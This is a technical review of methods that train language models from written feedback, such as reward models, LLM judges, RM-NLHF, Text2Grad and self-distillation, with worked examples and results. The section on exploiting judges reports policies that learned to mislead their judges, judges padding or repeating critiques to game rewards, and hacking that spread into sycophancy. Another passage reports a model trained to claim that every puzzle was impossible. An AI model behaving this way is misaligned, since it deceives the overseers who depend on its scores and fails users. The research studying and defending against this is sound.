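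In the Battleship test, the condition seems to have roughly held. Xu and colleagues checked 10 games by hand and found the true hypothesis among the model's proposals in about 96% of steps. But the feedback came from the game itself and was always accurate.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of false feedback in a film recommendation task by replacing requirements in the feedback with wrong ones. Their algorithm tests each named requirement several times before adopting it, and they compared this with adopting each requirement immediately. With accurate feedback, the success rate was 90% with testing and 23% without. When half the requirements were false, these rates fell to 60% and 8%.

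PPO-T has no equivalent check. The policy receives whatever reward the scoring rule gives, and further samples from the same reward model tend to repeat its errors. Checking the reward would require an independent source, such as new human judgements.

### No new human judgement

In the theory, feedback comes from an environment that has the answer. The seq2seq reward model has only the same preference pairs as the scalar model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) uses a standard result called the data processing inequality to show what this implies. If $J$ is the annotators' judgement, $D$ the preference data and $M$ a reward model trained on the data, then

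$$I(J; M) \le I(J; D)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Training a reward model can lose information about what people want but can't add any, and neither can sampling new responses from the policy.

Each label picks one of two responses, so it contains at most one bit of judgement. The 20,000 labels for dialogue summaries contain at most 20,000 bits, or 2,500 bytes. The summaries contain far more text, but GPT-4 supplied only the choices. The 26,000 safety labels contain at most 3,250 bytes of human judgement.

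A reward model also has knowledge from pretraining. It may already represent the difference between accurate and inaccurate summaries, and a few thousand labels may be enough to show which people prefer. Zhou and colleagues claim that language feedback improves RLHF "without additional annotations", which is plausible if they mean that their model extracts more from the same labels, but the rewrites can't contain preferences that the annotators never expressed.

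It is still unclear why rewriting would extract more information than scoring. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* addresses the related question of why training a separate reward model helps at all if it can only lose information. Its hypothesis is that a reward model is simpler than the best policy and therefore easier to learn from preference data. This gives little support to the seq2seq approach, because writing a preferred response looks harder to learn than scoring one.

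A written correction can supply much more than one bit of information. If the policy gives "Saturday" a probability of 2%, replacing "Sunday" with "Saturday" provides about 5.6 bits about that word alone and shows where the mistake is. A reward model trained on choices between two responses may infer such a correction, but the annotators never provided it.

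## Turning written critiques into rewards

Annotators can also write down what is wrong with a response, so a reward model doesn't have to infer it from their choices. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 turn such critiques, written by people or by stronger models, into a reward.

These methods differ in how much of the text reaches the policy. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* orders training methods on this basis, starting with those that keep the most:

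- Feedback-conditioned modelling keeps whole critiques in the training text.
- Self-improvement uses judgements to filter a model's own responses, then trains the model on those that pass.
- Process supervision reduces judgements to a score for each step.
- Preference shaping, which includes ordinary RLHF and DPO, reduces them to a single comparison or score.

The survey doesn't mention the seq2seq reward model, which fits best beside process supervision because it gives the policy several numbers for each response and no words. But the survey's ordering is based only on what the policy receives, not on how much human judgement went into it. A single score based on a person's critique may reflect more human judgement than a full rewrite by a model trained on people's choices.

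### Reward models that write a judgement

A generative reward model writes an assessment before it gives a verdict. The common pairwise form takes a prompt and two responses. For Ana and Ben's chat, it might write, "A gives the new day and the reason for the change. B mentions plans but leaves out what they are. A is better." Other versions take a single response and end with a grade. Researchers often call both kinds LLM judges.

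Developers commonly train a pairwise judge on ordinary preference pairs with GRPO. The judge writes several assessments of the same pair, and each earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The advantage of assessment $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

If six of eight assessments pick the right response, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right assessment has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of -1.73. Every token in an assessment gets the same advantage, so the judge has the same credit assignment problem as a policy trained on one score. If all eight assessments are right or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the judge learns nothing from that pair.

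To train a policy, developers have to turn the judge's text into a number. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had judges grade single responses from 0 to 9. They didn't use the written grade directly. They averaged the possible grades, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it:

$$s = \sum_{x=0}^{9} x\, p(x)$$

If a judge assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to the scores 6, 7 and 8, the reward is their weighted average, 7.2. Two responses that would both get a 7 can then have different rewards.

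Pairwise judges need another step, because a verdict on two responses gives neither of them a score. Comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 assessments. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reduces this to 14 or 15 with a double-elimination tournament, in which a response drops out after two losses.

In both cases, the written assessment can make the reward more accurate, but the policy still receives only one number per response.

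It is hard to tell how much developers rely on such judges for their released models, because a company's research papers don't show what its products use. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* lists the 2025 report on Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, among works that use written rubrics to improve a model's judgements and scores.

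### Right verdicts with unsound critiques

With only two possible verdicts, a judge can be right by luck. A judge that reliably judges half of all pairs and guesses on the rest picks the right response 75% of the time, and a third of its correct verdicts are guesses. Training on labels rewards those guesses as much as its other correct verdicts, and reinforces whatever critiques came with them.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a 2026 paper from Alibaba at the machine learning conference ICML, measured this problem and presented a method called RM-NLHF. The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each judge's main arguments with those in human-written critiques from HelpSteer3, a dataset of preference pairs. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was itself the judge, 26% of its correct verdicts came with an unsound critique, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for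 RM-R1, a judge with 7 billion parameters. On maths problems, by contrast, models very rarely reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning.

In one example, two responses explained the causes of the French Revolution. The judge picked the same response as the human critic, but it did so for the response's structure and wrote that both were factually correct. The critic had rejected the other response for its historical errors.

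A critique counts as "unsound" here if it differs from what people wrote, even though it may identify a real fault that they missed. The researchers checked the measure against 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with their labels on 45, and GPT-5-mini, the cheaper model they used in training, agreed on 42. Without a human critique for comparison, GPT-5-mini agreed on only 24.

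#### Rewarding agreement with human critiques

RM-NLHF gives the judge a bonus for making the points that people made. GPT-5-mini extracts the core arguments from both critiques and computes an F1 score, $S$. This score is high only if the judge makes most of the human critic's points and few others. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if the verdict is right and } S > 0.5 \\ 1 & \text{if the verdict is right and } S \le 0.5 \end{cases}$$

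where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. Suppose a person criticised the vague summary of Ana and Ben's chat for omitting the new day and for padding. A judge that mentions only the missing day makes one of the two points and nothing irrelevant, so $S$ is 0.67 and it earns the bonus. If it also complained about the tone and the lack of a greeting, $S$ would fall to 0.4 and it would earn no bonus.

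Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human-written critiques. For the rest, the researchers trained another model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the pair and the judge's critique, and they kept updating it as the judge changed. In a smaller test, half of the pairs had human critiques and MetaRM covered the other half. This worked about as well as having human critiques for every pair. Without MetaRM, using the bonus on one half and plain label rewards on the other did worse than using labels alone. MetaRM outputs a single number, so the method relies on a scalar reward model for 78% of its data, even though it was meant to improve on bare labels and scores.

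#### What the bonus added

The paper reports an average accuracy of 64.8% for the 7-billion-parameter judge on seven tests, but the seven results it lists average 63.4%. The same judge trained without the bonus averaged 61.6%. The gain is therefore about 1.9 points, rather than the 3.2 points based on the reported average.

The researchers also trained a policy for 100 steps with each of these two judges. Four language models compared the policies' responses on Arena-Hard-V2.0, a set of difficult chat prompts. The policy trained with RM-NLHF won 52% of comparisons on average and lost 39%, and its responses were shorter. Its lead ranged from 5 to 23 points depending on which model compared them.

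Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-ran RM-NLHF as a baseline in *EnGRICH* and found almost no benefit. They used 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of which had human critiques. Compared with training on labels alone, RM-NLHF raised average accuracy by 0.3 points with Qwen3-4B and lowered it by 0.2 points with Gemma3-12B. The team was testing a rival method, so it had less reason to find the best settings for RM-NLHF.

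Li and colleagues object that RM-NLHF reduces a detailed critique to a single similarity score. Their method turns human critiques into rubrics, lists of points that a good assessment should cover, and trains a generator to write rubrics for new pairs. A verifier marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ as the three counts, a right verdict earns a bonus proportional to

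$$\frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

The judge also uses the marks when all its sampled verdicts on a pair are wrong. It tries again with the marked rubric in its prompt, and if it succeeds, the rewards within the group differ, which gives it something to learn from.

EnGRICH beat label-only training by 3.3 points with Qwen3-4B and 2.9 with Gemma3-12B. But when the researchers stopped training the rubric generator after the initial stage, which used human critiques, the Gemma judge averaged 66.7%, below the 67.4% it reached with labels alone. Much of the gain therefore came from training the generator further, mostly on pairs that had only labels. Some of the benefit may also have come from Qwen3.7-Max, a stronger model that supplied the reference rubrics.

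Two other papers give evidence that a judge's reasons matter. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), written partly by members of Alibaba's Qwen team, reports that training on labels alone made a judge's reasons agree less with people's. Adding a reward for agreement with people's reasons beat label-only training by 5% on average. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the share of a judge's correct verdicts that rest on wrong reasons helps predict the results of RLHF with that judge, beyond what its label accuracy predicts.

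Even so, a judge that writes critiques isn't always better than one that only scores. In the RM-NLHF tests, the best scalar reward model with about 8 billion parameters averaged 68.7%, while RM-NLHF's 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4%. At larger sizes RM-NLHF did better, averaging 73.0% with 32 billion parameters, compared with 71.8% for a scalar model with 70 billion. The comparison is rough because the models had different training data and starting points, but it gives little reason to expect that writing critiques gives small models an advantage.

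### Matching a critique to the response

A judge's critique may identify the exact fault in a response, but that information is lost when the policy receives only a score. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) preserves the fault's location by matching the critique to spans (parts) of the response.

GPT-4o first reasoned about a response, wrote a critique and quoted the good and poor spans. It was instructed to quote only spans that the critique supported. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was then fine-tuned to write the same kind of output, a critique followed by the quoted spans. During reinforcement learning, this reward model assesses each response from the policy. Tokens in good spans get a reward of +1, tokens in poor spans get -1 and all others get 0. PPO trains the policy on these rewards, along with a KL penalty at each token.

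For the summary "Ben has to work late on Friday, so he and Ana move dinner to Sunday," a critique might read, "The reason for the change is right, but the new day is Saturday." The reward model would then quote "Ben has to work late on Friday" as a good span and "Sunday" as a poor one. The table compares the resulting rewards with the seq2seq scores calculated earlier for the same summary.

| Method | "Ben has to work late on Friday" | "so he and Ana move dinner to" | "Sunday" | Total |
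|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text2Grad | +7 | 0 | -1 | 6 |
| Seq2seq, if the rewrite starts with "Ben" | +7 | +7 | -1 | 13 |
| Seq2seq, if the rewrite starts with "Dinner" | -1 | 0 | -1 | -2 |

Text2Grad's rewards apply to the response's own words, so a different but equally good phrasing need not lower them. If the policy had written "shift dinner" instead of "move dinner", the same critique would apply and the rewards would be the same.

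Text2Grad's rewards depend instead on where the quotation starts and ends. If the reward model quoted "move dinner to Sunday" as the poor span, Text2Grad would penalize three harmless words along with the wrong one. Good spans also receive a point per token, so Text2Grad, like the seq2seq rule, encourages longer responses.

Omissions are harder to handle, since a missing fact has no words to quote. In one of the paper's examples, the critique is that a summary leaves out a character's worry that publishers might reject a manuscript. The spans marked as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", so the penalty falls on words that are in the summary. The seq2seq method also has some trouble with omissions, but its reward model can at least mark where it would have added the missing fact.

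The trained reward model reproduced GPT-4o's spans only roughly. On summaries, GPT-4o had also marked 58% of the tokens that the model marked as poor, and the model found 43% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as poor. These figures fell to 46% and 22% on general questions, but were 84% and 71% on code. Wang and colleagues argue that missing a fault does less harm than assigning a reward with the wrong sign, because a missed fault only leaves the policy with less to learn from.

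#### What the written reasoning contributed

*Text2Grad* (ICLR 2026) compares its method with ordinary PPO and with a version that had GPT-4o mark spans without first reasoning in words. The summary scores measure overlap with human-written summaries (ROUGE-L, multiplied by 100). The code scores are the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over four tests. AlpacaEval is a general test of how well a model follows instructions.

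| Test | PPO | Spans without written reasoning | Text2Grad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 26.2 | 27.5 | 29.1 |
| Code | 62.5 | 59.2 | 66.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 32.4 | 28.6 | 34.7 |

The paper's text reports a 6.7-point lead over PPO on summaries, but its table gives 2.9 points. The 6.7 figure is the lead over DPO.

The version in the middle column also rewarded individual tokens, which helps separate the effect of language from that of denser reward. It did worse than PPO on two of the three tests, and on code it did worse than the untrained starting model. Labelling more tokens didn't help either. Text2Grad normally rewards about 30% of the tokens in a summary, and a version that labelled about 70% scored only 19.6, apparently because many of the extra labels fell on function words such as "the" and "of".

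Dense rewards therefore helped only when they fell on the right words, and GPT-4o placed them better when it wrote out its reasoning first. The policy benefited from this reasoning without receiving it as text. The lead over PPO may also come from the extra information in GPT-4o's span labels, which a single score can't hold.

### Keeping the judge up to date

RM-NLHF and Text2Grad collect outside critiques before reinforcement learning starts. As the policy changes, its responses become less like the ones that were critiqued. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* tests collecting new feedback during training instead. The researchers train the policy against a proxy judge for a while, then pause so an expert can write feedback on the policy's latest responses. They use this feedback to update the judge, then resume training.

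One way of updating the judge put a rubric based on the expert's feedback into its prompt, and the other fine-tuned it to write assessments like the expert's. The comparison method trained policies directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 scored responses. For each way of updating the judge, the table shows how much of the improvement from direct training it recovered and how many times fewer expert assessments it needed.

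| Task and policy | Update method | Improvement recovered | Reduction in expert assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Qwen3-8B | Rubric | up to 35% | 50 times |
| Stories, Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning, less data | about 80% | up to 20 times |
| Stories, Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning, more data | 100% | 3 times |
| Experiment plans, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rubric | up to 35% | 30 times |
| Experiment plans, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fine-tuning | 100% | 10 times |

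Rubrics took few resources to produce, but after the first update, new rubrics brought little further improvement in either task. For experiment plans, they did no better than the judge's original prompt, which had recovered 39%. Choosing responses on which the judge was uncertain or disagreed with the expert worked no better than choosing them at random.

Larger Claude models served as the expert, so these savings have not yet been shown with human feedback. The study also counts assessments rather than hours. A person needs longer to write a detailed critique than to give a score, so the time saved would be smaller than the table suggests.

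The earlier story-writing comparison isolates the value of text unusually well. One judge was trained on the expert's full assessments and the other only on the expert's scores. Both learned from the same number of assessments and gave the policy one number per response, so the reward was equally dense. The policy recovered all of the improvement with the full-assessment judge, but with the score-only judge, over-optimisation set in within 200 steps after every update.

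Another version gave the judge the expert's written feedback without scores. It did as well as a version trained on the same amount of data with both feedback and scores.

This is stronger evidence for using language than the comparison between PPO-S and PPO, because no scoring rule complicates it. But it supports a somewhat different claim, because the expert's text contained reasons that its scores didn't, whereas the seq2seq reward model gets its text from the same labels as the scalar model. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

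### Whether a written judgement is harder to exploit

Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, tested whether a judge that has to give reasons is harder to fool than one that only outputs a score. They used grades from a "gold" judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, to train smaller judges based on Qwen3. Some of these reasoned in writing before giving a grade, and others gave the grade directly.

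On a fixed test, trained judges that graded directly and those that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge about equally well. But policies trained with the direct graders over-optimised in the usual way, and their gold scores fell, while policies trained with the reasoning judges earned high gold scores, including on prompts they hadn't trained on.

When the researchers examined the responses, however, they found that these policies had learned to mislead the judges instead of doing what the user asked. The policies also misled judges that were not used in training. On the creative-writing prompts in Arena-Hard-V2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, a policy built on Llama-3.1-8B beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The researchers had seen this kind of behaviour in early runs and had added a rule and formatting safeguards to the judges' prompt to prevent it.

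Written reasoning protected against ordinary over-optimisation, but the failure that replaced it was harder to detect because the gold score stayed high instead of falling. RM-NLHF's 13-point lead also comes from language models judging Arena-Hard responses. Nothing suggests that its policy exploited its judges in the same way, but human readers would need to check.

Judges can exploit their own training rewards too. An early version of RM-NLHF rewarded a judge for the share of the human critic's points it covered, and the judge learned to list as many criticisms as possible. The F1 score removed that incentive, but after longer training the judge began repeating the same critique. The researchers then used GPT-5-mini to check for repeated arguments.

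A weakness in a judge matters only if the policy finds it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies whether researchers can predict before training which weaknesses a policy will exploit. As a check, it includes a judge deliberately flawed to accept every answer of one type. One policy began to exploit the flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another policy, which the researchers hadn't seeded with answers of that type, wrote only 5 in 76,800 samples and never learned the exploit. A judge can therefore go unexploited in one training run because the policy never found its weakness, but be exploited in a longer run or by a different policy.

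Zhou and colleagues report no comparable test of the seq2seq reward model. This model rewrites the policy's response instead of writing a verdict on it, but the rewrite still depends on the text of the response. If text in a bad response made the model copy that response unchanged, the policy would earn a point for every token.

#### Defences

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a "Hacker" policy to find weaknesses in a fixed reward model and an "Auditor" to recognise the resulting responses from the reward model's internal activations. They report that an Auditor trained in one area also helps to suppress exploits in others. They also found that exploits spread between areas. A Hacker trained to game coding tasks became more sycophantic without any reward for it. The work concerns learned reward models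 in general, so it doesn't establish that an Auditor would catch responses written to mislead a reasoning judge.

Regular feedback from an independent expert is another defence. Ye and Benton stop training against a rubric-based judge when the expert's scores fall. This works only if the policy can't mislead the expert too. Since gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both gave high scores to misleading responses, a stronger language model may not be independent enough.

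#### Computing cost

Written judgements take a lot of compute because the judge must generate one for every response the policy samples. Liu and colleagues used 32 A100 GPUs to train the policy and another 32 to run the judge. A full run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or roughly 3,800 GPU-hours for the judge alone. A scalar or seq2seq reward model needs only one forward pass per response.

RM-NLHF also makes the judge slower to train. With some of the work running in parallel, each training step took 196 seconds instead of 156 for the 7-billion-parameter judge, and 766 instead of 655 for the 32-billion-parameter one. The calls to GPT-5-mini cost extra. Text2Grad's reward model writes a critique and quotes spans for every response, though Wang and colleagues describe the added training time over PPO as modest.

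## Training on the feedback text itself

In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues fine-tuned language models on revised responses. A model wrote each revision after reading a person's comment on an earlier attempt, but the training text did not include the comments. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, describe the method as raising the probability of a revision given only the original prompt, if the revision is better than the first attempt. Ji and colleagues did much the same when they fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on Aligner's corrections. The fine-tuned model learns nothing from revisions that fail, and the comments affect it only through the revisions.

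Newer methods give the policy the feedback text during training instead of only turning it into a reward. But users want a good answer on the first try, before any feedback exists. Each method therefore needs a way to transfer what the policy does with feedback to prompts without it.

### Asking for a response that earns praise

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, train what they call a feedback-conditional policy. The training data consist of a prompt $x$, a response $y$ from the starting model and a comment $c$ on that response. They put the comment in front of the prompt and maximise

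$$\log \pi(y \mid x, c)$$

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on both good and bad responses. If Ana and Ben's vague summary drew the comment "Easy to read, but it leaves out the new day", the model learns to write that summary when the comment comes first. After training, a user puts praise in front of the prompt, such as "Accurate, complete and concise", and the model writes a response that fits the praise. Mixed comments are useful too, because a model that has seen "right day, but wordy" and "short, but the wrong day" may be able to write a short summary with the right day.

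With a perfect fit, the policy would be

$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, P(c \mid x, y)$$

where $P(c \mid x, y)$ is the chance that response $y$ draws comment $c$. Luo and colleagues show that this is also the best policy in RLHF if the reward is the log probability of praise and the KL coefficient $\beta$ is 1.

Suppose a judge praises long summaries 61% of the time and short ones 39%, and the starting model writes both equally often. When asked for a summary that earns praise, the model writes a long one 61% of the time. In the earlier length example, a scalar reward with $\beta = 0.02$ favoured the long summary by billions to one.

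But Luo and colleagues repeat the process. The model answers with praise in its prompt, GPT-5-nano comments on the new answers, and training continues on those. If the model fitted each round perfectly, every round would multiply the odds by 61/39. After ten rounds they would be about 88 to 1, the same as with a scalar reward and $\beta = 0.1$, and after fifty they would equal the odds with $\beta = 0.02$. Real training takes only a few steps per round and varies the praise, so the odds should grow more slowly, but keeping the feedback as text doesn't remove its bias.

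Luo and colleagues ran into a loop of this kind. When the praise in the prompt mentioned conciseness, the model wrote shorter answers, which drew more praise for conciseness, so its answers kept shrinking. Once they removed comments about length from the prompts, the answers grew steadily longer.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and on general reasoning. GPT-5-nano supplied both the comments and the scores for the GRPO baseline. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

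| Training | Maths | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| RFT | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Feedback conditioning, one round | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| RFT, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Feedback conditioning, repeated | 38.7 | 47.8 |

The repeated version matches the best scalar baselines in final accuracy but doesn't clearly beat them. It was no faster than GRPO on maths, where both peaked within about 30 steps.

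The model learned to use the comments. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, it got 68.5% right when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when it contained harsh criticism, compared with 63.8% for the starting model.

The title's claim to do without scalar rewards needs some qualification. The researchers chose one right and one wrong answer to each training question, which requires a way to check answers, and they used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which comments counted as praise. There was also little reward hacking in the GRPO runs, where higher scores from GPT-5-nano came with no loss of accuracy. The results therefore give little support to the researchers' suggestion that their method avoids reward hacking, which they base on its matching GRPO's accuracy with lower scores.

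### Learning from a second attempt

Song and colleagues use the feedback to get a better answer, then train the model to give that answer unaided. They call the setting reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF) and this method self-distillation, or RLTF-SD. The model writes a first attempt $y_0$ to prompt $x_0$, a critic comments on it, and the model writes a second attempt $y_1$ with the first attempt and the comment in its prompt. The update follows the direction

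$$A\, \nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x_0), \qquad A = R(x_0, y_1) - \text{average reward of the first attempts}$$

The model generated the second attempt from a prompt that contained the critique, but this formula uses the attempt's probability given the original prompt alone. Song and colleagues add this update to ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts.

In the earlier example of Ana and Ben's chat, suppose a correct summary earns a reward of 1 and any other summary earns 0. The model makes four first attempts. One reads "Ben has to work late on Friday, so he and Ana move dinner to Sunday," and the critic writes, "You have the wrong day." The second attempt is the same sentence with "Saturday", which earns 1. Only one of the four first attempts got the day right, using different wording, so their average reward is 0.25 and the second attempt's advantage over that average is 0.75.

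Without the critique, the model's probabilities for the last position are the same as in the earlier example: 0.90 for "Sunday", 0.02 for "Saturday" and 0.08 for all other words combined. Training raises the logit of "Saturday" by $0.75 \times 0.98$, or about 0.74, times the step size. On the same scale, it lowers the logit of "Sunday" by 0.68 and those of the other words by 0.06 in total. The logit of a word the model already gave a probability of 0.9, such as "late", rises by only 0.075. The weights therefore change mostly to make "Saturday" more likely after this chat, although every word in the sentence has the same advantage. The seq2seq scoring rule does not raise the logit of "Saturday" in this way.

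If the second attempt had failed, its advantage would have been -0.25, and training would have made it less likely.

The formula compares each second attempt with the first attempts, whereas GRPO would normally compare it with the other second attempts. When the critiques work well, the second attempts are often all correct, so GRPO's usual comparison would give them all an advantage of zero. With eight second attempts that each have a 95% chance of being right, this happens 66% of the time. With the first attempts as the baseline, the advantage disappears only when the model does as well without the critique.

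The other choice is whether to use importance weights, the usual correction for training on text that came from a different prompt. The weight is the probability of the text without the critique divided by its probability with it. If the critique raises "Saturday" from 0.02 to 0.85 and lowers "Sunday" from 0.90 to 0.05, a corrected summary gets a weight of about 0.02 and one that repeats the mistake gets 18. Weighting makes the estimate right on average, but it nearly erases the useful samples and greatly magnifies a few others. Song and colleagues left the weights out. This biases the estimate, but they found that training was more stable and accurate.

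### Rescoring the first attempt

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, do without a second attempt. In their method, SDPO, the model reads the feedback and then recalculates the probability of each token in its first attempt. The model with the feedback in its prompt acts as the teacher, and the same model without it is the student. The loss compares their predictions at every position:

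$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $f$ is the feedback, and the update changes only the student's predictions. In effect, each possible next token has its own advantage, which is the log of the ratio of its probability with feedback to its probability without feedback.

In one example, Qwen3-8B had to write a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$, and its answer included $n$. The feedback was "Don't include n." When this feedback was added to the prompt, the model's probabilities changed noticeably at only a few tokens, which made it possible to locate the error without a corrected solution to compare against.

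With the probabilities from the dinner example, "Sunday" has an advantage of -2.9 and "Saturday" has +3.7. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's, so "Saturday" becomes more likely even though the policy has never written it.

SDPO is the closest of these methods to the seq2seq reward model, since both rescore the policy's own response. But SDPO uses the full probabilities instead of only matches and mismatches, and its teacher needs no preference pairs because the feedback comes with each response.

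Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, where the feedback consists of error messages and failed tests. Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO, compared with 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. The gain grew with the size of the model. On very hard problems, training with SDPO on a single question found a solution in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

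SDPO was also tested on science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was whether an answer was right. A successful attempt at the same question served as the feedback for failed ones. Over five tasks and two models, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. Chemistry accounts for about nine-tenths of that gap. SDPO was slightly worse than GRPO on biology with both models, and its results on the other tasks were small gains and one loss.

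### Predicting the critique

Song and colleagues' other method, feedback modelling (RLTF-FM), makes the critique itself something to learn. Alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts, the model reads a prompt and its own response, and training lowers the loss

$$-\lambda \log \pi(c \mid x, y)$$

where $c$ is the critique it received and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. For the summary that ends in "Sunday", the model learns to predict "You have the wrong day." Nothing in this loss teaches it to write "Saturday". But predicting the critique takes some internal representation of which day is right, and the policy can draw on the same representation when it writes.

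The argument for training on the feedback text is strongest when the model rarely succeeds. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of attempts earn a reward, it takes on the order of $1/\epsilon$ attempts to estimate which way to change the policy. On one of Song and colleagues' puzzles, the starting model succeeded 0.1% of the time. A critique gives the model a sentence to learn from after every failure. Song and colleagues prove that training on critiques changes parts of the model that rewards alone leave nearly unchanged, but the proof covers only a simplified policy trained on a fixed batch of responses, and it assumes that the critiques are varied enough.

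The experiments used critiques from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of first attempts that were correct, with no feedback at test time. One GRPO baseline was trained on single attempts, and the other was also trained on second attempts with the critique in the prompt.

| Test | Starting model | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
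|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix (grid puzzles) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, after training on DAPO | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500, after training on DeepMath | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |

Final accuracy improves over single-attempt GRPO by 2 to 8 points on maths and by very large margins on two of the puzzles. Song and colleagues conclude that just putting critiques in the prompt does little to improve first attempts. Binary Matrix is an exception, since GRPO with two attempts got nearly the whole gain there.

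In some puzzle runs, ordinary reinforcement learning led the model to claim that every problem was impossible, the closest parallel in these experiments to the blanket refusals in Zhou and colleagues' safety task. Critiques helped the model move away from this answer.

The content of the critiques mattered too. When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with only a correct-or-incorrect verdict, RLTF-SD did worse on both tests they tried. But the critic had about 30 times as many parameters as the model being trained, so some of the improvement may come from the larger model's knowledge, which was unavailable to the GRPO baselines in one-attempt training.

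### Putting revisions into ordinary reinforcement learning

Critique-GRPO, from 2025, uses critiques to keep GRPO from stalling when every sampled answer fails. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that after GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B still failed 29% of its training questions in all four attempts. It solved 55% of those questions when the prompt included step-by-step critiques of its answers. It solved 7% when the critiques only marked the answers as incorrect, with or without the correct final answer.

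Critique-GRPO samples several answers to each question. If none is right, the model revises them with the critiques in its prompt, and a few of the revisions join the group, with correct ones taking priority. Suppose eight answers fail and one correct revision joins them. The average reward is 1/9, so the revision has an advantage of 0.89 and each failure has -0.11. Without the revision, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. The update then treats the revision as an answer to the original question.

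*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) builds on this with a method called GOLF. GOLF gives the model all the failed attempts and their critiques together, so it can combine their good parts. If one summary has the right day and another has the right reason, the revision can include both. By default, GOLF adds a successful revision only when every original attempt has failed. It also trains the model to revise well.

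Both methods change how much each word of a revision counts, with a function they take from earlier work. In GOLF it is

$$f(u) = \frac{u}{u + 0.1}$$

where $u$ starts out as the importance weight described above, calculated for each token. Without the function, "Saturday" would have a weight of 0.02 while a word that the critique didn't affect would have 1. The function changes the strength of the update to about 0.15 for "Saturday" and 0.08 for the unaffected word, so the corrected word now counts almost twice as much.

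#### Results on maths and code

Zhang and colleagues trained on 4,000 maths problems and tested on eight sets of maths, science and general questions. The table gives average accuracy in percent for different kinds of critique.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best GRPO baseline | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| Critique-GRPO, told only whether the answer was right | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| Critique-GRPO, also given the right final answer | 45.3 | 66.3 |
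| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critique | 47.1 | 68.3 |

Revising and reweighting add 2.0 and 1.6 points even when the critiques contain almost no information (the difference between the top two rows). Step-by-step critiques add another 2.5 and 2.2 points, so a little over half of the total gain comes from what the critiques contain.

In a separate breakdown for Qwen2.5-7B, language feedback adds 0.6 points and the reweighting function adds 3.1. This split understates the value of the critiques, because the function has nothing to reweight unless a critique has led to a revision. Most of the 4.4-point gain in the average comes from AMC23, a test with only 40 problems. Accuracy there rose from 40.0% to 62.5%, a difference of nine problems, which contributes 2.8 points.

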